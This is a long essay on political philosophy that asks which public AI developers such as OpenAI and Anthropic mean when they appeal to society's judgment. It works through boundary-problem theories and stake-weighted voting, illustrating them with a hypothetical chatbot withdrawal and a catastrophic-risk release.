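# Who counts as the public when AI developers appeal to society's judgment

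## How AI developers appeal to society, and the publics they might mean

A few companies build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Each company decides how its models behave by default, when a new model is ready for release, and how much risk of accident or misuse to accept. Managers usually make these decisions in private, as they do most business decisions. But the decisions also affect people who have never bought anything from the company, and in 2025 and 2026 the companies' leaders said repeatedly that they should not be deciding alone.

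An appeal to society is a developer's claim that a decision rests, or should rest, on the public's judgment rather than its own. If the appeal succeeds, the decision gains legitimacy, which means that the way it was made gives people reason to accept it even when they disagree with it. The losing side in a fair election has such a reason, but a customer who dislikes a company's new terms of service usually does not and can only leave. Political theorists call the people entitled to take part in a collective decision the demos. Election law defines the demos for a national vote, but developers who appeal to society have mostly left theirs vague.

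### What developers have asked the public to do

AI developers variously ask people to accept a risk, set the pace of development, or choose how a model behaves by default. In a weaker form of appeal, people approve a product by using it.

In October 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the most direct request for people to accept risk. Asked on a Politico podcast how OpenAI's view of new AI rules differed from Anthropic's, he said "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's agency, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*. He would not trade wide access for a guarantee of no major hacks and no scams. He said people should accept "bounded risks" that they understand but refuse catastrophic ones. Less than two weeks earlier, he had told the UN Security Council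 that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*.

It would be unfair to quote the October remark without that exception, but someone still has to sort the bounded risks from the catastrophic ones. The test Altman gave at the UN was that companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. A strong case still leaves some small chance of catastrophe, and whoever judges the case decides how small a chance is acceptable. Altman was also recommending an answer to the world rather than asking it for one. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objected that nobody had elected Altman to make the trade.

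In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, under the heading "Democratic Coordination", he proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones.

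In Amodei's essay, "democratic coordination" means coordination among companies based in democratic countries, not a public process for setting the pace of AI. Amodei also wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that a slower pace would leave time for public deliberation. But the say he describes is over how AI is used, while companies and governments would arrange the slowdown itself.

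Altman endorsed the call within hours and Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", according to Landemore and Tang's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes that a global citizens' assembly set the pace. OpenAI had already made the point about pace in more openly political terms. In a June 2026 statement quoted by the regulatory news service MLex (2026), it wrote that decisions about the pace of AI should not rest with "any one lab, company, or special interest group" and belong to democratic processes. In a text on state and federal law, OpenAI specifically named democratic governments as the proper decision-makers. It also looked forward to a "US-led global AI framework" that would grow out of laws in California, New York and Illinois, so the public behind a global rule would be that of one country.

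The central text on model behaviour is OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025). It opens with the principle that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone, and introduces a survey of about 1,000 people on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The next few lines refer to "all of humanity", then to "all the people we serve", then to "the public", as though these were one group. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's aim as AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". It also explains that anyone at OpenAI may propose changes to the Spec and that staff from across the company approve the final updates. OpenAI credits public feedback with many past changes, so outsiders do influence the Spec, but they don't vote on updates.

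Most of these statements say that developers should not decide alone. In its published principles, OpenAI wants key decisions "not just made by AI labs". Its text on state law uses the phrase "not solely by frontier labs", and Altman told the Security Council that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions "alone". Lehane (2026), writing as OpenAI's head of global affairs in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, applied the same limit more widely, saying that no company, industry or government can meet the challenge alone. "Just", "solely" and "alone" all leave the developer a share in the decision without specifying how large it is, so a company that consulted a thousand people and then did as it pleased could arguably still meet this standard.

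The appeal through use is harder to identify. In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). OpenAI has likewise argued that distributing power broadly makes societies more resilient, and that access to AI matters for this reason. Neither company claimed that using a chatbot means approving of it. But if a company treats access to its tool as a way to distribute power, a large number of users can start to look like a mandate. Use is a poor basis for one, because people use software when their employer requires it or their friends use it, and those who stay away have no way to register an objection.

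### Two readings of the appeals

On the generous reading, developers mean what they say but cannot act on it alone. Axios's *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly see a race they cannot safely slow on their own. A company that slows down alone loses its position and may not make anyone safer, so a sincerely worried company would ask an outside authority to restrain everyone. Some of the leaders' statements are also awkward for them. Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covers an essay in which Amodei listed AI companies among the risks and warned that they could use their products to "brainwash" users. OpenAI backed a California law that requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report any loss of control over a model. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the company asked for the law to also cover monitoring during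 development.

Sceptics point to the timing. The Star, in *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), noted that the pledges resurfaced while OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to raise capital, and that each had announced a preliminary filing for a stock market listing in early June. PBS News reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press the two companies appeared to be seeking public favour and setting the terms of their own safety protocols. Appealing to society also benefits a company, whether or not the company intends it, because a society that accepted the risk shares the blame when harm occurs.

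Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he objects that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants governments to require of others, and that Amodei is not worried enough to delay going public. Karpf also doubts the comparison with banking, where the government places supervisors inside banks and can fine the banks. Austin makes a similar point about a standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting up in the autumn of 2026. The companies modelled it on the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, which works because a federal agency oversees it, but no such agency oversees the new body.

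It is hard to tell from this evidence what motivates these appeals, since a frightened company and a calculating one would both ask for rules that bind their rivals. Supporting a law is better evidence of sincerity than giving a speech, though weaker if the law mostly requires what the company already does. It seems more useful to ask whether the public could overrule the developer. OpenAI kept final approval over model behaviour. The companies did ask states to limit the pace of AI development, but the states disagreed with one another. *Tech leaders to UN* (ABC News, 2026) reports that, in the Security Council, Britain's foreign secretary said the executives were right that the world could not leave prevention to them, the White House science adviser rejected new global governance structures, and China's ambassador wanted every country free to choose its own AI technology. Because states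 can disagree in this way, even a sincere developer needs to specify whose answer counts.

### Five candidate publics

An invented case shows why it matters who counts as the public. A company has an old chatbot model that only subscribers can use. The model is warmer than its successor, and some subscribers have organized their daily routines around it. Criminals can also trick it more easily into writing convincing fraud messages. The company can keep the model for another year or withdraw it, and promises to do what the majority of the public wants.

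- **Paying customers.** There are ten million of them, and six million want to keep the model. It stays.
- **All users.** This is roughly OpenAI's "all the people we serve". The free version brings the total to 200 million. Free users cannot reach the old model and would mostly prefer the company to spend the computing power on theirs; 40% of them, or 76 million, side with keeping it out of sympathy. That makes 82 million out of 200 million, and the model goes.
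- **Citizens of the developer's country.** They are the public of "democratic governments", if only one government acts. Suppose the fraud falls mainly on people abroad while the jobs are at home. A narrow majority sees no reason to interfere, and the model stays.
- **Everyone exposed to the consequences.** Anyone with a phone can receive a fraudulent message, which makes about five billion people. Most of them have never used the model and gain nothing from it, so it goes by a wide margin. This is the public that the all-affected principle picks out, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.
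- **Humanity, including future people.** Future people cannot vote, so someone would have to speak for them, and there is not much to say on their behalf about one more year of a chatbot. On how fast to build systems that might escape human control they could have more at stake than everyone now alive.

Nobody in the example changed their mind. The answer switched between keep and withdraw three times because the company redefined the public, and a company that can choose its public after seeing the polls can choose the answer it gets. None of the five publics is an absurd choice. For example, subscribers chose the product and pay for it, citizens have courts and legislatures that can hold a company to the result, and people abroad bear the harm.

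### Stake and intensity

A head count also treats all these people alike, although the decision would barely affect most of them. Suppose 200,000 of the subscribers are dependent users, meaning people whose work, emotional life or daily functioning relies on a particular AI system, so that changing or removing it would be a serious loss to them. (Some users described themselves this way when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model.) It seems natural to give each of them more weight than a free user with a mild preference about computing power. There are two different reasons for doing so, which people often confuse.

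One reason is stake, which is how much a decision affects a person's interests. The other is intensity, which is how strongly the person cares about the decision. Both are usually high for a dependent user, but one can be high when the other is low. A subscriber who opens the old model once a month may sign every petition to save it, out of loyalty or dislike of the company, and lose very little when the company withdraws it. A retired man who will lose his savings to one of the fraud messages next spring has an enormous stake but no feelings about the decision, because he has never heard of the model.

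The retired man's position is typical of diffuse risk, a possible harm to a large population in which no one can name the victims in advance. If each of the five billion exposed people has a one in 100,000 chance of losing their savings if the model stays up for the year, that comes to 50,000 victims. Each of them may lose as much as a dependent user would, or more, but hardly anyone writes to a company about a risk that small. The 200,000 dependent users know who they are and what they would lose, so a developer that judged opinion from its inbox would hear from them and from almost none of the people exposed to the risk.

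Developers therefore have reason to look for people who have a stake but stay silent, though this doesn't justify dismissing those who do write. Someone who protests bitterly about losing a chatbot is often reporting a real loss that outsiders can't easily measure. Strong feelings aren't limited to users, either. People can be very frightened of an AI danger that turns out to be small, or calm about a large one, so a developer that treated fear as a measure of risk would be making the same mistake as one that counted petitions.

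## Democratic theory on who is entitled to a say

Developers need a basis other than their own preference for deciding which public counts. A vote doesn't settle the matter, because someone must first decide who can vote. Political theorists use the term "boundary problem" for the question of who belongs to the demos. Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost entirely neglected it. Frederick Whelan named the problem in a 1983 paper that also gave the most pessimistic account of it.

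Whelan argued that requiring the people affected by a decision to make it leads to a regress. Someone must first decide who is affected, and that choice may well determine the result. If that choice must also be democratic, the affected people should make it, but nobody yet knows who they are. Each vote would need an earlier vote to define its electorate. Whelan concluded that democracy is a way for an existing group to make decisions and cannot create the group. Dahl also thought that democratic ideas give no definite answer about who belongs to the group.

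Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, gives a real example of the problem: the Good Friday Agreement, the peace settlement in Northern Ireland. Voters in Northern Ireland and the Irish Republic approved it in referendums, while the British government acted for the people of Great Britain. An old-style Unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have called either of those electorates a gerrymander. Both could be sincere democrats, and counting votes more carefully would not resolve their disagreement about who should vote.

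One answer is to let every society define its own people, as the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, recounts Dahl's reply. If any self-chosen electorate will do, Britain was arguably a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote, and the American South was no less democratic for excluding its black citizens. The same objection applies to a developer that declares its subscribers to be the public and then runs a scrupulous vote among them, because even a flawless vote may be held among the wrong people.

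### The all-affected principle

Arrhenius, a Swedish philosopher, thinks that Whelan and Dahl gave up too early. His solution, which he first defended in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (2004), is a version of the all-affected principle that gives some form of influence to everyone whom a decision "relevantly" affects. He imagines that the United States government plans an atmospheric nuclear test and expects the fallout to kill several people. A test over the Nevada desert would expose only Americans to the fallout, while near the southern border the wind would carry it only to Mexicans. The government holds a referendum of its citizens, who choose the border by a large majority. If territory defines the demos, no one has grounds for complaint. Sweden's Barsebäck nuclear plant, built within 40 kilometres of Copenhagen, raised a similar problem. Swedish voters controlled the choice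 of site through their parliament, and the Danes had almost no influence over it.

Whelan and Dahl both objected that the all-affected principle would require a new electorate for every decision. Arrhenius concedes that this makes it useless as an everyday procedure, but he proposes it as an ideal. A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, need not calculate well-being before every act. She can follow rules of thumb such as keeping promises, and judge those rules by the ideal. Similarly, the all-affected principle is a standard for ranking real arrangements. It ranks a Swedish decision with Danish participation above one without.

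Arrhenius argues in reply to the regress that Whelan had no reason to demand a vote on who is affected. He says the question should be investigated instead, by combining a theory of which interests count with an analysis of how each option would affect them. In 2004 he had also remarked that the regress ends anyway once everybody is included, but he later withdrew this because nothing guarantees that each earlier ballot has a wider electorate than the one after it.

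This seems logically right, but someone has to investigate whom a model affects. When the developer does it, its own staff choose which harms to study and when to stop looking, and they have an incentive to reach a convenient answer. Outsiders can use Arrhenius's ideal to criticize the result, but the ideal doesn't specify who should investigate.

### Goodin's route to a near-universal demos

The political philosopher Robert Goodin accepts the same principle but draws a much more radical conclusion from it, in an argument he made in 2007 and restated in *Democratically Binding* (2011). The argument depends on whether the relevant interests are those that a decision actually affects, will probably affect, or could possibly affect, three options that Angell and Huseby (2020) list in *The All Affected Principle*.

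1. Start with the people whom a decision actually affects. Who they are depends on what the voters decide.
2. What the voters decide depends on who the voters are. The electorate therefore can't be known until after the vote, and the definition is circular.
3. To break the circle, include everyone whom any possible outcome of the vote would affect, whether or not that outcome wins.
4. The options on a ballot come from an earlier choice about the agenda, and that choice affects people as well. So include everyone whom any possible outcome of any possible ballot might affect.
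5. Some possible decision of almost any powerful body could affect almost anyone. The demos is then more or less the whole world, for every decision.

Goodin adds that including too many people does no harm. If people vote only on their interests, those with nothing at stake will vote at random and cancel one another out. Including everyone would also resolve the complaint about constantly changing electorates, since one global electorate would vote on everything.

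The argument depends mainly on its fourth step, which Arrhenius rejects. If one policy gives group X ten units of benefit and takes ten from group Y, while a second gives X five and leaves Y unaffected, then Y has ten units at stake whichever policy is chosen. Identifying who has a stake is therefore not circular, and nobody needs to include people who would have had a stake in some other choice. If the effects are uncertain, each person's influence can shrink with the probability, which would leave most people with almost no influence on most decisions. Song doubts that this would do much to narrow who gets a say in the decisions of powerful states. An American trade decision may affect the basic interests of many Latin Americans but only minor interests of many Americans, in which case the Latin Americans would get the larger say.

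Arrhenius is more convincing than Goodin on circularity, but Goodin's point about agendas is hard to dismiss when a company writes the questions. A developer that asks whether its chatbot should be warm or neutral has already decided not to ask whether it should build companion chatbots at all, a question that concerns more people. Goodin's claim that the extra voters are harmless looks weaker. He notes that the argument fails if unaffected people do not vote at random, and people with no stake in a chatbot's manner will not. They may vote out of distaste for the company or disapproval of people who confide in machines.

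### Nozick's suitors

In 1974, the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick challenged the principle's basic premise, arguing that being affected by another person's choice, even deeply, need not entitle anyone to a share in it. In his example, four men propose to the same woman. Her decision will change all of their lives, and perhaps the lives of other people who hoped to marry one of the four, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. The philosopher Lars Bergström extended the objection, arguing that because nearly everything a person does affects somebody, the principle would leave individuals only trivial matters to decide for themselves.

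Arrhenius replies that Nozick misreads the principle. "Relevantly affected" need not cover every kind of disappointment, influence need not mean a vote, and different people can have different amounts of influence. He argues that the woman's interest in choosing her own husband is so basic that she should have a veto. The suitors may still try to persuade her, but she may tell them to stop.

The reply saves the principle but makes it much less informative. If the principle can assign anything from a veto to a trivial right, such as sending flowers, then a theory of basic interests determines how much say each person gets. *Who Should Decide?* (Valentini 2024) makes a similar objection using a university appointment. The decision affects the candidates most, but it would be absurd to put them on the appointment committee. Even if the candidates are excluded, a vote of the whole department,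 a small committee, or a committee with outside experts could each be reasonable. Which is best depends on what makes for good teaching and research there, and can't be explained by who is affected.

*Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (Miller, 2020) distinguishes between having one's interests considered and having a part in the decision, which seems the most useful distinction for AI. When firms bid for a government contract, their employees may have a lot of money at stake. The officials owe each bid fair consideration, but they don't owe the employees a part in the decision. Similarly, a user who depends on an AI system and a person who could lose their savings to fraud can both insist that a developer take their interests seriously, but it doesn't follow that either should have a vote.

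How far considering people's interests can replace giving them a say depends on trust. A selection committee can usually judge candidates impartially because it gains nothing from picking a bad one. A developer earns money from releasing a model and bears only part of the harm, so its promise to consider everyone's interests is less trustworthy. Nozick's example of a woman choosing whom to marry is also persuasive because the decision is about her own life. That reason doesn't apply to a company deciding whether to expose strangers to fraud or something worse.

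### The people a rule binds

Many theorists prefer the all-subjected principle, which sounds narrower. It holds that everyone bound by a rule, or coerced under it, should have a say in it. The argument for it starts from personal autonomy. Coercion makes one person an instrument of another's will, and those who use it must justify themselves to the people they coerce. A criminal law coerces people by commanding and threatening them, while a tariff may ruin a foreign exporter without commanding him to do anything.

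Limiting a say to the people a state coerces or binds by law may not narrow the public much. The philosopher Arash Abizadeh argued in 2008 that border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, because guards will use force against anyone who tries to cross without permission. He concluded that foreigners have a claim to take part in setting a state's border policy, and that the demos has no natural boundary. Arrhenius reaches a similar result from ordinary law. Swedish law binds him to wear a seat belt even if he never gets into a car, because the authorities could prosecute him if he rode without one. By the same reasoning, South African law binds everyone on earth, since anyone who went there and broke it would be liable.

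Miller objects that subjection matters when it actually shapes a life by opening some options and closing others, which a hypothetical threat from a distant state does not do. This is plausible, but it moves the all-subjected principle towards its rival, the all-affected principle, because it makes subjection depend on how much a law affects someone. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) accept that consequence in *Enfranchising all subjected*. They reconstruct the all-subjected principle as sympathetically as they can, find serious difficulties in the best version, and suggest treating it as a subset of the all-affected principle, which they think must supplement it in any case.

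The Barsebäck nuclear plant shows why a supplement is needed. Swedish safety rules did not bind the Danes, but an accident would still have harmed them. Similarly, most of the danger from a badly controlled AI model is to people for whom the developer never made any rules.

### Keeping the state, or giving up on a single principle

Song thinks both principles neglect what democracy needs to work. She considers political equality part of what democracy means, so people need equal rights and something like an equal chance to influence decisions. That equality depends on solidarity, because people who don't care about one another won't listen to opposing views or pay for the schools and welfare that let poorer citizens take part. A global demos would be too large for such solidarity. Electorates that formed anew for each decision would be too unstable, and people would spend most of their energy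 arguing about who belonged. Territorial states already enforce rights, sustain some mutual trust, and give representatives a known group to answer to. Song therefore concludes that the demos should normally be the citizens of a state, with the other principles used to adjust it, for instance by giving votes to long-term foreign residents.

Her evidence on size is thin. Studies find that turnout is highest in very small countries such as Malta, but the main difference is between those countries and all others, so we can infer little from them about moving from a country the size of India to the whole world. Her point about stability is stronger, and it counts against developers' consultations as well as global democracy. A survey brings strangers together once, the group then disbands, and no representative has to answer to it afterwards.

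In a paper in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, edited by Bowman (2022), Goodin replies that states historically drew their electorates by geography because neighbours affected one another more often and more deeply than strangers did. Proximity is no longer a reliable proxy for being affected. This explains why borders once made sense, but a global electorate would still have to build the courts and trust that Song wants from almost nothing.

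Miller shares Song's values but thinks the question under debate is too narrow. He distinguishes the constituency (the people who decide) from the domain (the area and people their decisions apply to) and the scope (the matters they may decide). Oxford's city council can decide about rubbish collection in Oxford but not about health services, and this isn't undemocratic. When the three don't match, adding voters is only one possible remedy, and it may not help, because a permanent majority can still outvote the newcomers.

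This gives three remedies when a developer's model endangers foreigners. The company could let them take part in the decision. It could keep the model and its effects out of their country. Or someone could take the decision away from the company, so that it no longer decides how much danger to impose on anyone. Appeals to society nearly always concern the first remedy. The third seems more natural for the gravest risks, because the company's power to make the decision is a bigger problem than its choice of whom to ask.

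Valentini denies that any single principle fits all cases. In her view, democracy is a set of institutions, such as free elections and universal suffrage, that serve equality, stability, basic rights and other values under the right conditions. Who should decide depends on which of these values a practice serves and on what is feasible. She gives an example from 2016, when she was an Italian citizen living in Britain. Donald Trump's election as American president probably affected her more than Britain's vote to leave the European Union. Yet her exclusion from the British referendum seemed a greater wrong than her exclusion from the American election, because Britain could easily have let long-term European residents vote, and they had moved there on terms that the vote might revoke without their consent.

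Dependent users are in a similar position when a company changes or withdraws their model. Their grievance may rest less on the size of the loss than on a one-sided change to an arrangement they had reason to rely on. A company can reply that its terms of service always allowed the change. The same objection applies to Valentini's argument, because member states always had the right to leave the Union, and she admits that her argument depends on how one reads an implicit contract. Even if the argument succeeds, it supports giving existing users notice and consultation, but not authority over the risks that the model poses to others.

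### Whether the principles reach a private company

Theorists developed these ideas mainly for states, and Dahl's version of the all-affected principle referred to the decisions of a government. Ian Shapiro extended it to institutions from the family to the workplace, and Archon Fung to any organization whose actions regularly or deeply affect people's interests. Those versions clearly cover a large AI developer. The all-subjected principle is harder to apply to a company. OpenAI, for example, can close an account, but it cannot fine or imprison anyone, and a user who dislikes its rules can leave.

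Many people would argue that the public already has a say over AI developers through legislatures and markets. Citizens elect representatives on equal terms, and those representatives can ban a product, require tests or make a company pay for harm. The company and its customers decide whatever the law leaves open, and customers can take their money elsewhere. On this view, a developer needs no popular mandate for its chatbot's tone, just as a newspaper needs none for its editorials, and a company that claimed one would be competing with the institutions that have it. Democratic control of a product can also be oppressive, because a majority who never use a chatbot could vote away something harmless that a minority values.

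Erman and Furendal argue in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* that a body needs authorization to decide on behalf of others. This can come directly, as when citizens elect the European Parliament, or by delegation from an elected body. Nobody has authorized technology companies in either way, so they represent only themselves, even if they pass on citizens' concerns faithfully. At best, they can become what Erman and Furendal call "agents of democracy", which strengthen values such as transparency and accountability without acquiring a right to decide for anyone. A consultation may therefore improve a developer's decision and make it easier to scrutinize, but it cannot make the developer the public's representative.

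The rest of the view is weaker. Erman and Furendal's ideal is that the people whom AI affects decide its goals together, which requires much more than choosing what to buy. Purchases give the most influence to people with the most money and none to people who never buy. They also give customers influence only when they can switch to another company, and Erman and Furendal note that the cost of advanced AI restricts breakthroughs to a few rich companies. Legislatures give people more equal influence, but each answers to its own citizens, and a legislature that has not yet passed a law on AI has not necessarily approved of what companies do. Fung and Gray describe the people left out as those whose interests a state's decisions profoundly affect, but who have no way to influence the state through its territorial democracy.

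The legislatures-and-markets view seems broadly right for matters of taste in a competitive market. It fails when a product harms people outside the transaction, because a person who switches to a safer chatbot can still be harmed by other people's use of a dangerous one.

### Whether AI alignment needs democratic justification

Aligning an AI system means making it behave as it should, so someone has to decide how it should behave. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of deciding: an epistocratic approach, in which the rules come from experts in ethics or their theories, and a democratic approach, in which they come from the people the system affects.

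The case for democracy begins with the fact that reasonable people disagree about what is right, and about whether there is a single right answer. If a developer could prove that its rules were correct, the proof would justify imposing them. Since it can't, it needs another justification, which a fair political procedure might provide.

Steingrüber and Baum find that neither of the usual arguments fills the gap easily. One, that democratic rules would be better rules, often relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, according to which a majority becomes almost certain to choose correctly as the number of voters grows. The theorem would also apply to a large panel of experts. It assumes that voters judge independently, that each is more likely to be right than wrong, and that a correct answer exists. The last assumption is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty that motivated the argument.

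The other argument is that rules chosen by experts coerce users illegitimately. Its defenders must show that a model's behaviour can coerce people, that this coercion would be illegitimate, that a democratic procedure would fix this, and that an expert procedure could not. Even the first claim is difficult to show, because a chatbot that declines a request is more like a shop assistant who declines one than like a policeman, at least while other chatbots exist. The comparison with the shop would no longer hold if one company's model became the only route to a job or a public service. Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgment and public participation, with safeguards against monopoly.

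The right mixture surely differs between decisions. How warm a chatbot should be is mostly a question of values that moral expertise does little to settle. Most people have no informed opinion on how likely a model is to escape control, which is a question of fact, but deciding what likelihood is tolerable also depends on values.

### Two decisions compared

The views above would include different people in different decisions by the same developer. One decision might be how to set a chatbot's default manner, such as how warmly it talks to lonely people. Another might be whether to release a more capable model that has a small chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe.

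| View | Default manner | Release with catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| All-affected, in Arrhenius's version | Users in any country, and people close to them | Everyone alive, with someone to speak for future people |
| All-affected, in Goodin's version | Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone, with legal duties to future people |
| All-subjected | Users, if the company's terms count as binding rules | Few of those at risk, since the release commands nobody |
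| Song's state-based demos | Citizens of each state where the company sells, through their laws | Citizens of the state that regulates the developer |
| Miller's three questions | The company may decide, within the law | States, by agreement with one another if the danger crosses borders |
| Valentini's case-by-case view | Probably the company, with attention to users who relied on the old manner | No fixed list; it depends on basic rights and on what is feasible |
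| Legislatures and markets | Customers | Voters of whichever state can stop it |

Under Arrhenius's version of the all-affected principle, most non-users have no claim to a say in a chatbot's default manner. The wife of a man who talks to a chatbot every night may well have one. A stranger who merely finds the habit disgusting has none, because Arrhenius excludes "nosy preferences" about other people's private lives, even when they cause real distress. Users and non-users both have a claim when the risk is catastrophic, since either could die, though only users get anything in return.

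Letting each state's public decide works tolerably for questions about a chatbot's manner, because France can regulate a chatbot sold in France, but it works badly for catastrophic risks. France can forbid the sale of a dangerous American model, but the ban would protect nobody if the model escaped control in America. The French would be in the same position as the Danes who lived across the water from Sweden's Barsebäck nuclear plant, exposed to a danger they had no vote on. Miller allows that rules negotiated between states can be legitimate without a vote of everyone they concern, and such rules are probably the most that existing institutions could achieve here.

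**Children.** Both decisions affect children, and neither customers' choices nor elections give them a direct say. Goodin would have guardians speak for them, as parents already do when they vote with their children's interests in mind. Parents usually know their children and care about them, though he suspects that grandparents might be more disinterested. A guardian is especially useful in decisions about a chatbot's manner, because a lonely teenager may enjoy a manner that isn't good for them.

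**Future people.** Guardianship breaks down over longer periods. Goodin imagines that everyone has two children and that a generation lasts 30 years. After 300 years, he says, each of us would have 256 living descendants, each with 256 ancestors from our time. (Ten doublings make 1,024, which strengthens his case.) Nobody can care about so many unknown people as a parent cares about a child. He therefore proposes legal duties to the future, perhaps with a commissioner to complain when the state breaks them. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, denies that the all-affected principle requires such duties, because he thinks we cannot affect people who live several generations from now. Extinction makes this dispute harder, since it would leave no future people to complain, and they would have lost something only if never existing can be a loss.

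If Goodin is right, today's majority has no authority to sign away the interests of people who cannot vote. A developer could win a vote of every living person on whether to release the dangerous model and still lack permission from many of those with the most to lose.

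## Democratic theory on how much say each person should have

Deciding who belongs to the demos does not settle how much each member's view should count. Robert Dahl raised this problem in 1956 with a case in which a bare majority slightly prefers one option and a large minority strongly prefers the other. Majority rule gives the majority its way, and Dahl doubted that anyone would want this in every case.

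Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, use the example of two couples deciding how to spend the evening. Three of the four people don't much mind, but Mr Smith is exhausted and couldn't bear to do anything except sit and talk. Most people would let him have his way. The political theorist Henry Mayo nevertheless held in 1960 that a lukewarm majority should overrule passionate dissenters, and Kendall and Carey complain that he hardly defended this. They worry that a political system that ignores intensity will lose the cooperation of the people it overrides, though they don't think people should win merely because they care intensely.

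Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, describe a community voting on a park that 10,000 people value at $100 each and that 11,000 people would each pay $2 to avoid. The park loses, although it would have produced a net benefit of $978,000.

Dahl did not think a voting rule could solve the problem. Casella and Sanchez (2020) explain in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* that he thought intensity was too hard to observe, and that nobody could easily say when a minority cared enough to deserve an exception. Later theorists were more hopeful. Some would give more power to people with more at stake, while others would let voters show how much they care about an issue by concentrating a limited supply of votes on it.

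### Power in proportion to stakes

Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, points out that if people have a right to take part in a decision because it affects their interests, it isn't obvious why those with much more at stake should have only an equal say. He imagines a decision that seriously affects a thousand people, in which a million unaffected people can also vote. The thousand all have a vote, but the million can outvote them.

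Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, accept this consequence and build on it, proposing that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. Equal votes are right for a national election because citizens have roughly similar stakes in who governs them. People with no stake should have no formal power, so Brighouse and Fleurbaey would exclude many people whom Goodin would include. If only one person has a stake in a matter, as each person does in their own thoughts, that person should have complete power over it, so the principle supports individual rights as well as votes.

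Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes by how a decision affects a person's flourishing, which is broader than money or preferences. They stress that feeling strongly about an issue is not enough to earn extra power. In the earlier chatbot example, the retired man at risk of fraud would therefore get more power than the occasional subscriber who signs every petition.

They also prove a theorem about what weighting achieves. Let I(x) measure how well a person's interests fare under option x. Let f be a rising function that is concave, meaning that it flattens out as it rises, so the same improvement adds more to f for a badly off person than for a comfortable one. A prioritarian, who thinks that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, ranks options by adding up f(I(x)) for everyone. Now hold a vote between options x and y in which each person's vote has the weight

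|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

Each person's vote is weighted by how much the choice between x and y affects them, adjusted for how well off they are. If everyone votes for the option that serves their interests better, the weighted majority always ranks x and y as the prioritarian would. This is because x wins when the people who do better under x have more total weight than those who do worse, which happens exactly when the total of f(I) is higher under x.

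Take three users of a chatbot and let f be the square root. Ada relies on an old model. Her interests stand at 49 if the company keeps it and at 16 if the company withdraws it. Ben and Carl are better off and use the newer model, which would improve if the company stopped paying for the old one. Their interests each stand at 81 if the company keeps the old model and at 100 if it doesn't. Ada's weight is 7 − 4 = 3, while Ben and Carl each have a weight of 10 − 9 = 1.

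With equal votes, Ada loses by two to one. With weighted votes she wins by three to two, which matches the prioritarian totals of 25 for keeping the model and 24 for withdrawing it. But she would have lost if the weights had been the plain differences in interests, because she has 33 at stake and the other two have 38 between them. The result therefore depends on the choice of f, which is a moral judgment about how much priority badly off people deserve. The three users can't settle that choice by a weighted vote, because the weights depend on it.

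The weights must also be set separately for each pair of options. Suppose the company could keep the old model but add stronger fraud filters. Ada has a lot at stake in whether the model is kept and perhaps almost nothing in whether it has filters, so a single weight for the whole decision would misrepresent both stakes. Under ordinary majority voting, A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A. Weighting each pair also prevents such cycles, because each option has one total and the higher total always wins.

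One objection is that if anyone knew the stakes this precisely, there would be no need to vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that it is possible to know how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which option they prefer. A government may know that a new road matters a lot to a village without knowing whether the villagers want it. This reply is weaker in the chatbot case, because it is fairly obvious what a dependent user or a likely fraud victim would choose. Here a weighted vote is little more than a cost-benefit calculation, and people would argue about the weights instead of the options.

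### How large a stake a small minority needs

Suppose a share p of people oppose a change and everyone else supports it. If votes are weighted by stake, the opponents win only if p times their average stake exceeds (1 − p) times the supporters' average stake. The opponents' average stake must therefore be more than (1 − p)/p times the supporters' average stake.

| Share opposed to the change | How many times larger their average stake must be |
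|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 999 |

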